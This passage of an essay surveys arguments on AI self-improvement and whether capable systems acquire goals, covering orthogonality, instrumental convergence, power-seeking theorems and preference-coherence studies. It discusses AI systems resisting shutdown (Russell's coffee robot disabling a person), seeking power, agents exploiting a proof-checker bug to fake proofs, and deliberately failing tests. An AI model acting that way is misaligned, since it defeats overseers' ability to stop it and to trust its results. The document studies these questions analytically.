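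Thorstad argues persuasively against a long intelligence explosion that continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Most of his objections don't rule out a shorter, smaller acceleration, and evidence from inside AI companies is more directly relevant to that possibility than the history of other technologies.

### What the laboratories report

Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic describe the most systematic attempt to gather it in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026). They sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far Claude had automated it. By this self-reported measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work under human supervision in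 August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the rating of any particular task.

Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are consistent, because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking up staff time, the staff could concentrate on the other 74 per cent and get through everything about 35 per cent faster. Checking Claude's work and waiting for experiments would both reduce that gain.

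Other self-reported figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic said that the amount of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but eight times as much code isn't necessarily worth eight times as much. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This result is more interesting, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks most likely to slow the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company finds AI coders useful, but it didn't publish the starting share.

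The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026) from OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as flat while scores on other tests were rising. If he is right, AI is not improving at the work the loop most depends on. But scores can also stay flat because a test is hard and gives no credit for partial progress, so results from the next few models will be better evidence than these results alone.

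More than twenty researchers take the prospect more seriously in a paper published the same month. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. As the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in September 2026, they write that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if AI can handle projects of that length, the effect on the pace of progress would still depend on chips, experiments and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

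Earlier forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predictions, gave an 8 per cent chance.

### Who keeps the loop going

AI can speed up AI research without wanting to improve itself, although Good's example of a machine that designs its successor by itself may suggest such a desire. Acceleration depends on how much research AI can do, how much compute it needs and how hard the next idea is to find. Burtsev describes self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including the staff, the chips and the organisation that puts each new model to work. This self-improvement can be strong even when people approve every step, if they approve good results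 quickly, and it can be weak in a fully autonomous system if most of the results fail their tests.

Knapp had argued that an AI without motives would not improve itself, but the company can supply the motive, whether that is profit or fear of a rival. If a manager orders each step, every system can stop when it has finished its task, and none needs a wish to improve itself or any idea that it is part of a loop. (Eric Drexler has developed this picture of automated research without a single unified agent.)

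The people in this loop also take time. A two-day approval hardly matters when each generation takes six months, but it becomes the slowest step when a generation takes an afternoon. A company racing its competitors would then have a reason to let an AI system decide what to try next, and to give it a standing goal instead of separate orders.

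## Whether goals follow from general intelligence

A company may give an AI system a standing goal because giving it separate orders takes up staff time. Many people who worry about AI make the stronger claim that a generally intelligent system will end up with goals even if nobody tries to give it any.

The best argument that goals follow from general intelligence starts by defining general intelligence as the ability to get results in unfamiliar situations. A system can do that reliably only if it chooses actions for their expected results, tries another approach when one fails and avoids undoing its own work. The easiest way to predict what such a system will do is to ask what it is trying to achieve. Whatever its goal, the system will usually do better if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and meets no interference. The argument doesn't require the system to resemble people or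 to have fear, ambition or consciousness.

### Any goal, any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. He called this the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

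A very clever machine that counts sand could understand why people find its work pointless and still carry on, much as a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer and keep smoking. People often object that the machine would see that the work is pointless and stop. In reply, Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. The thesis doesn't require Hume to be right, because a strong enough standing desire could outweigh any motivation that beliefs produce.

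Bostrom takes another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

The thesis has some limits. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack comes sorted by suit because the manufacturer arranged it that way. Bostrom himself says that we might predict an AI's goals from its designers' intentions, or from a human mind that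 it copies. The thesis is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to guarantee kindness, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence brings goals with it.

### Goals that help with almost anything

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took precautions. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and gathering resources. For example, an AI whose final goal is to count grains of sand will count more of them if it keeps running, nobody reprograms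 it to count shells, and it has more cameras.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. Software can copy itself, so the sand counter doesn't need to protect any one computer as long as another copy keeps counting. An agent might also change its own final goals, for example to convince a trading partner that it will keep a promise.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Ward, Semler and a co-author, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, since an agent that has dropped a goal can no longer fail at it. This seems right about the agent after the change but less persuasive about the agent before it, because an agent that wants to count sand and can foresee losing that goal can also foresee that sand will go uncounted.

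These instrumental goals are not human-like motives. A person who avoids death usually fears it, whereas the sand counter avoids shutdown only because shutdown would leave grains uncounted. If switching itself off somehow got more sand counted, it would do so. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so helps with many other goals by keeping people out of trouble. (The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell have argued in public over whether machines need an instinct for self-preservation before they would protect themselves.)

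Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes a similar point with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. A saw must have a hard blade to cut wood, but it has no desire for hardness. Fourie argues that people impose ends on AI systems through design, training and use, and that reaching those ends then requires certain conditions. For example, an AI that has to run a warehouse for a year needs electricity for that year.

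Neither of Bostrom's theses therefore predicts machines that are jealous, proud or afraid. He even thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. But he wrote that in 2012, before companies trained their leading systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

### What a definition of intelligence assumes

One well-known definition seems to make goals part of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave the definition a mathematical form:

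Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K is the environment's complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more. One with a three-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a five-bit description has a weight of 1/32.

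The reward is part of the environment. Before an agent can be scored on a maze, someone has to decide that reaching the exit earns points. A high score means the agent is good at getting whatever reward the environment offers, just as a perfect score on a driving test means the driver can reach a destination the examiner picked, whether or not the driver wants to go anywhere. The definition therefore assumes a goal and can't show that intelligence produces one.

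Legg and Hutter don't read their definition as proof that intelligence requires goals. In Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, they, Genewein and their other colleagues consider it possible in theory to separate high capability from agency. For example, a system could answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing any goals of its own.

### The coherence argument

Another argument meant to show that goals follow from capability uses an example about money. Suppose a customer prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa and tea to coffee, and will pay a dollar to swap any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea, then pays a dollar for cocoa, another for coffee and a third for tea, so she ends up with the drink she started with and three dollars less. If she brought $99, a seller could repeat these trades 33 times, until she had no money left.

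The seller can do this because her preferences run in a circle. If she ranked the drinks from best to worst, she would trade up to her favourite and stop. Similar arguments apply to people who judge risks inconsistently. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worth 50, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected utility of 5.

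Another argument, the coherence argument, is that training, competition or self-correction will remove habits that waste resources. Very capable systems would then act as if they maximise some utility function, which looks a lot like having a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces a version of this step to Yudkowsky and is sceptical of it.

Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if the history containing exactly those twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The customer with the drinks can be one too, if she values the swapping itself, just as people pay to ride a Ferris wheel that leaves them where they started. Knowing that a system maximises some utility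 function therefore rules out no behaviour, and can't be used to predict whether the system will resist shutdown.

The argument rules out a great deal if utility depends only on a few results in the world, such as which drink the customer has and how much money is in her purse. Going round in circles is then plainly wasteful. But that restriction isn't part of the theorem, so somebody has to assume that the system cares about results of that kind, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. Shah thought that goal-directed AI might well arrive for other reasons, including the commercial value of agents.

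In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result requires complete preferences, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Suppose that Ana can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, even after the Lisbon salary rises by €100 a year. The raise would have settled the matter if she had been exactly indifferent, so her preferences are incomplete.

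Thornley argues that Ana can protect herself from exploitation with a single rule, which is never to choose an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Suppose she has the Lisbon job with the extra €100 a year and agrees to swap it for Oslo, since she doesn't prefer either. If she then swapped Oslo for Lisbon without the extra, she would have lost €100 a year. Under the rule she refuses the second swap, because she has already turned down Lisbon with the extra €100. She still has no preference between the two cities.

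John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such gaps can leave an agent worse off when chance is involved. They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a decision. For example, suppose Priya and Tom own a shop together. Half the deals they are offered earn Priya $3,000 and cost Tom $1,000, and the other half earn Tom $3,000 and cost Priya $1,000. If each owner vetoes the deals that would lose them money, the shop makes none. If they agree in advance to accept every deal, each gains an average of $1,000 per deal. An agent with gaps in its preferences could have the same reason to commit to a policy that fills them.

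This is a good reply for agents that can foresee such choices and commit themselves in advance. But it shows only that an agent may gain by completing its preferences, not that every capable system will do so. Shah's objection also still holds, because an agent can have complete preferences about twitching.

### Why staying on usually wins

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assume that an agent has a goal and examine what follows. The agent receives a reward for each state of its world, and they work out which action is best under most of the possible ways to assign those rewards.

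Suppose, for example, that an AI can either let its owner shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose whether to make tea, sweep the floor or water the plants. Each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn at random, independently of the others and from the same range. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require the AI to stay on, so staying on is best three times in four. With 99 things to do instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

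The AI in this example stays on because staying on leads to most of the possible outcomes, not because it wishes to survive. If shutdown led to three outcomes and staying on led to one, three-quarters of the possible goals would favour shutdown.

The result doesn't depend on the exact range of rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for worlds in which one action leads to a copy of everything another action offers, and more. That often happens when an agent can be shut down or destroyed, because a destroyed agent has only one future.

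"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the best reward an agent can get from a given position, averaged over the possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown gives an average of 1/2. Staying on lets the AI choose the best of three outcomes, which averages 3/4, so it gives the AI more power and is also the better choice for most goals.

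The action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is the better choice only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average. Similarly, a helicopter licence would be extremely useful in a few careers and a slight waste of time in most, so it could raise people's average prospects even though most of them would do better without it.

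### How much random goals can predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He uses decision theory to work out what it would be rational for a superintelligent agent to do in many situations. He finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

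A simple example shows the bias against chance. Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and she gives each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, which tends to fall near the middle of the range, so it is less likely to be the best of the three options. She chooses it about 29 per cent of the time, rather than the 33 per cent expected if each option were equally likely to be best.

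Staying switched on is the favoured option in the tea and plants example because of the bias towards having more choices later. But Gallow warns that keeping choices open isn't the same as surviving. For example, a bunker might keep Sia running for a thousand years with almost nothing it could do.

Gallow's more important objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop on the way to develop new technology. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* makes the same distinction.

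Some people answer that gathering resources would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes knowledge of Sia's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises the buyer's chance of being rich but makes nearly every buyer poorer, so it isn't obvious whether it promotes wealth.

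These objections weaken the thesis, but Gallow's one-off decisions are a poor test of it. The usual reason to gather resources is to be in a better position for later decisions, and a one-off decision has none after it. When Gallow looks at sequences of decisions, he finds the bias towards more choices.

Tarsney tries to work out how much of the thesis holds. In his framework, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about everything it could from the other position, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and almost certain to if that position widens its possibilities in every direction. Surviving usually puts an agent in a more powerful position, since a running agent can normally do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. But this assumes that the agent gives up nothing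 to survive, and Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve giving something up.

Once they do, it can be impossible to say which of two options gives more power. One version of his proof has four possible outcomes. A "shield" lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "lever" lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

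| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent wants the shield if it is easy to please and the lever if it is hard to please, so nobody can predict its choice from power alone. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could solve this problem.

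He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. An AI with a real chance of getting it would have reason to try under most goals, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required a large sacrifice. An AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength would have no such chance, and the thesis would then be of little use in predicting its behaviour. The speed of progress therefore has some bearing on the question of goals, because a system far ahead of all others is more likely to have the chance.

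In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have power without reducing anyone else's. He describes friends ordering a pizza who would each defer to any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend's power would limit another's.

### Goals that come from training

Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Gallow raises this objection himself and then sets it aside. He suggests that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the other desires it might have had. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. In the shutdown button example, a developer could give shutdown the highest reward whenever the owner asks for it, so that complying is always the system's best option.

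The theorems use random goals to represent ignorance about which goal a system has. Somebody who doesn't know which way a train is going may think both directions equally likely, even though the driver didn't choose the direction at random. Knowing how the training works is more useful for predicting what a trained system will do than counting possible goals.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the theorems to agents that don't choose perfectly. If changing the settings of a decision-making method can easily redirect it from one outcome to another, then under most of its settings the method will still tend to choose from the larger set of outcomes. This makes the theorems more relevant to real AI systems, since none of them chooses perfectly. But the result is still about the number of settings, and training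 may be far more likely to reach some settings than others.

Training doesn't reliably produce the goal the developer intended, either, because quite different goals can earn the same high score. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played competently and looked as if it was pursuing a goal, but throughout training, going right had worked as well as going for the coin.

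In that experiment, the AI's apparent goal was wrong but closely related to its training, and the AI did not try to gain power. This result supports neither the random-goals view nor the idea that an AI will want what its developers asked for. Fourie notes that direct evidence of instrumental goals remains limited, although researchers have written a great deal about them.

### Long tasks with obstacles

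In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a system that completes long tasks has to keep finding ways around unforeseen obstacles, and that this is already much of what people mean by wanting something. By "behaviorist" he means that he is describing what a system does, not what it feels.

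Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI to renew her licence. The website is down, so the AI phones the council. The form needs a signature from a partner who is abroad, so it arranges an electronic one. The council rejects the floor plan, so it finds an architect. The owner couldn't have written instructions for all of this in advance. If the AI gets the licence here and in a hundred other cases with different obstacles, it is goal-directed in the same way as a thermostat, but far more resourceful.

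This argument is better than the one from coherence because it starts from what a capable system has to do. It also explains why a system could interfere with its own shutdown without any general wish to survive, since being switched off halfway through is another obstacle to getting the licence.

But the goal may last only as long as the task. A taxi driver who works his way round roadworks to get one passenger to the station will work just as hard to get the next one to the hospital. His persistence doesn't show that he has a favourite destination. An AI could likewise pursue the licence persistently on Monday and a tax return on Tuesday, with no final goal connecting them. The argument also doesn't show how far a system will go to reach its goal. The driver stops at red lights, and training can discourage some ways of reaching a goal as well as reward the result.

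A 2026 case study described by Genewein and colleagues shows both persistence and its limits. Researchers gave a group of AI agents increasingly hard mathematical conjectures to prove at a simulated conference. When the agents began to struggle, one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on problems that were still unsolved. But several agents pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

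Soares would expect the cheating, since the agents met an obstacle and looked for a way round it. The boycott is harder to explain by persistence alone. Agents in the same experiment responded to the same opportunity in opposite ways, so being able to find the bug didn't determine what an agent did with it.

### Whether more capable models are more coherent

If capability pushes systems towards consistent goals, larger and better models should already have more consistent preferences than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model's answers can vary and some models favour whichever option comes first.

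They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility has an average, m, and some random spread, s. The chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is:

P = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92 per cent of the time. A model whose choices fit this pattern closely behaves as if it has a stable, though slightly noisy, ranking of outcomes.

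The larger models' answers fitted a utility function better and contained fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues put the chance below 1 per cent for the largest models. They also asked open questions that didn't list the options as a pair, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

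Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics doubt that such figures show definite values. A forced choice doesn't let a model answer that all lives are equal, so a slight leaning in its answers can become a large difference in utility. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that minor changes in how researchers present a question can greatly alter the cultural preferences models express.

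These criticisms weaken particular results, such as the trade-offs between lives, more than the overall trend. If the answers were only noise, larger models wouldn't have fewer cycles. But giving consistent answers isn't the same as having a goal. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people talk about them, and do nothing to bring about the better ones. The open-ended questions come closer to testing whether a model would act on its rankings, but the models still only had to answer in words.

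Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested something closer to action in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether capable models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. To find out, they gave models the same task many times and split the errors into a systematic part and a random part:

total error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. If a kitchen scale reads 30 grams too high on average, with a typical spread of 40 grams, its squared bias is 900 and its variance is 1,600, so its incoherence is 1,600 out of 2,500, or 64 per cent.

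The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every case, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more its errors came from variance. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were sometimes only as coherent, or less so. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve, larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

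The two studies measure different things, which may be why they seem to disagree. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for short choices between outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues examined errors, including those made during long tasks. A model can state the same preferences every time and still make different errors when it acts on them. In a long task, a small random difference near the start can also send two attempts in quite different directions, even if the model has the same aim in both.

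Incoherence is also a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier. These made-up figures show how:

| | Error from bias | Error from variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Larger model | 5 | 10 | 15 | 67% |

The larger model has half as much random error as the smaller one, but it counts as more "incoherent" because its systematic error has fallen even further. Such a model could have more consistent preferences and still make mistakes that are mostly random.

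Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, but their measure could miss some kinds of steady pursuit. For example, if a model deliberately failed an exam by giving a different wrong answer each time, its errors would count largely as variance even though its goal never changed. Developers can also reduce random error by running a model several times and combining the answers, as they already do with exam questions, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions such as deleting a company's files.

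Both studies used models much less capable than the strongest of late 2026. Their results fit a modest version of the claim that goals come with capability, namely that better models give more consistent answers about what they prefer. The results don't show that models pursue those preferences through long tasks, or where the preferences came from. Larger models are also better at reproducing patterns in their training data, most of which people wrote, so they could be more consistent because they imitate human preferences more closely.

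## Where human-like motives could come from

A machine might acquire fear, ambition or rivalry by imitating people. Something like natural selection might also produce such motives in machines, as it did in animals. Engineers who copied a human brain would copy its motives too.

### The argument from evolution

Many sceptics think that machines will have no will to survive or dominate because they did not evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In an extract published by Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he blames the fear of a robot takeover on a muddled idea of intelligence as a wish-granting potion that creatures have in different amounts. On this view, a machine with more of it than humans would rule over them, as humans rule over animals. Pinker answers that intelligence finds the means to an end but doesn't supply the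 end. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a taste for power because both came from natural selection, in which creatures compete.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence doesn't itself create an urge to dominate. They compare it to horns, an adaptation that doesn't make an animal want to fight. People easily confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, they write, because among primates intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. Natural selection also built a survival instinct into even the simplest organisms, but AI systems never went through that process, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

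LeCun and Zador also compare intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

The elephants are good evidence that a clever animal need not want to rule others. But they all try to stay alive, so they are not evidence that a clever machine will let people switch it off. The argument from evolution, which Stross also used, rules out one source of self-preservation in machines. LeCun and Zador's conclusion that robots "will remain under our command" holds only if every other source is missing too.

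### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter objected that power and survival help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then gave the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of shutdown. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

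A little algebra shows what the example depends on. Let V be the reward for delivering the coffee, p the chance that the person switches the robot off, and c the cost to the robot of pressing the button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is (1 − p)V. If it presses the button, it gets V − c. Pressing is better when:

pV > c

In Russell's example c is zero, so any chance of shutdown is enough to make the robot press the button. If p is 5 per cent and V is 1, the expected value is 0.95 if the robot doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. If the designers add a penalty of 0.2 for interfering with people, the expected value of pressing the button falls to 0.8, so the robot leaves the person alone. But if the coffee is worth 10, the expected value is 9.5 without pressing the button and 9.8 with pressing it, so the robot presses it despite the penalty.

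LeCun mainly replied that designers would include such a penalty. He compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes, and said that developers could add new terms to the objective whenever a problem appeared. He also thought that a specialised machine could defeat one that had gone wrong. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, which increases c in the formula. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely to be the first answer anyone would try.

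Russell answered that he had claimed only what follows in the case he described. He doubted that designers could write down the right objective in advance. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks after noticing the bad effects. Russell saw this as an example of capable people putting the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an example of people noticing such mistakes and fixing them. Both descriptions are accurate, but Facebook's engineers could fix their system because it did nothing to stop them. Russell and LeCun disagreed about whether a more capable system would also allow this.

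Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a survival instinct. The machine needs a goal that shutdown would block, some understanding of this, a way to prevent the shutdown, and no stronger reason not to. This refutes the view that only evolved creatures would resist shutdown, but it doesn't show how often real machines will meet all of those conditions.

The coffee robot avoids shutdown only for the sake of its task, like Bostrom's sand counter, so the example doesn't establish fear. As LeCun pointed out, the robot's reason to keep running disappears once it has delivered the coffee. The example doesn't establish ambition either, because running the café wouldn't help a robot whose only task is to deliver one cup.

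Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. If one goal gives it a reason to preserve itself, the others can outweigh that reason. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. People also often stop a machine because they have seen something going wrong, so a machine that cares about avoiding harm should take a shutdown request as a warning.

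In a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin Hill doubts that a computer can want anything. She notes that nobody thinks a printer is driven to consume the world's paper when it produces one blank page after another. She finds no place where a want could arise in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, only places where a programmer could write in a goal. A programmer wrote in the goal of Russell's coffee robot, yet the person still ends up disabled. Hill distinguishes a machine that turns against humanity from one that behaves harmfully in a way its programmers didn't foresee. Russell's robot is the second kind, so his argument doesn't depend on whether a want can arise in a machine.

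### Whether a mind can run on one goal

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nothing truly intelligent could pursue a single goal, as Russell's robot does. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it many separate ways to judge what helps or harms it. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Pain, curiosity, attachment and social rules guide behaviour in other situations, and they often conflict. A very hungry man eats whatever is in front of him, then remembers his diet once he is less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because each value keeps the others from going to extremes.

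Creatures also use their values to decide what to ignore. Heylighen argues that a machine without values would face the same explosion of possibilities that defeats brute-force search in chess. For example, a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, it would have more rust to deal with. Heylighen concludes that such a machine could never carry out the instrumental goals that people worry about.

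Heylighen is right that a system needs a sense of relevance, but it can acquire one by practising for a single goal, as AlphaZero did with chess. AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and it learned from its own games which moves deserved attention. It never examined every possible line of play, and it had no hunger or pain to guide it. Even without a plan for every possible obstacle, a machine can also have a reason to deal with a person who could switch it off.

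Heylighen's account fits language models better. They learn what is relevant from text by people with many different values, so they acquire preferences along with knowledge. Companies and users then favour the models they find useful. This is a kind of selection, but it rewards models for pleasing people instead of competing with them. He expects this to produce flattery, and he worries more about chatbots that encourage a user's delusions than about ones that seize power.

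He is less convincing when he argues that a language model will give ethical answers by default because most published writing condemns murder and theft. Published writing also includes crime novels, war memoirs and court reports, and a model that could predict only decent behaviour would predict all of them poorly.

### Copying a brain

A machine could get the motives that evolved in people directly if someone copied a human brain. Robin Hanson explores what might follow in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, model how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole model on a computer.

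An accurate emulation of a person would remember that person's childhood and want what the person wanted. The engineers wouldn't need to understand ambition to copy an ambitious woman. Emulations would therefore have human motives, such as fear of death and rivalry, along with human-level capability. These motives would come from copying a person, and a machine that reached the same level in another way need not have any of them.

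Computing power also has its simplest effect in emulation. Once the model works, running it on a computer ten times as fast produces a person who thinks ten times as fast and has the same jealousies as before.

Even in an exact copy of a human brain, motives might take an unfamiliar form. Hanson expects that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred very productive people, so the mix of temperaments would differ from today's. He also imagines workers who copy themselves for an afternoon's task and end the copy when the task is done, and he suggests they could come to see this as closer to losing a memory than to dying. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, so this remains speculation. Today's leading systems come to resemble people in another way.

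### How a text predictor learns characters

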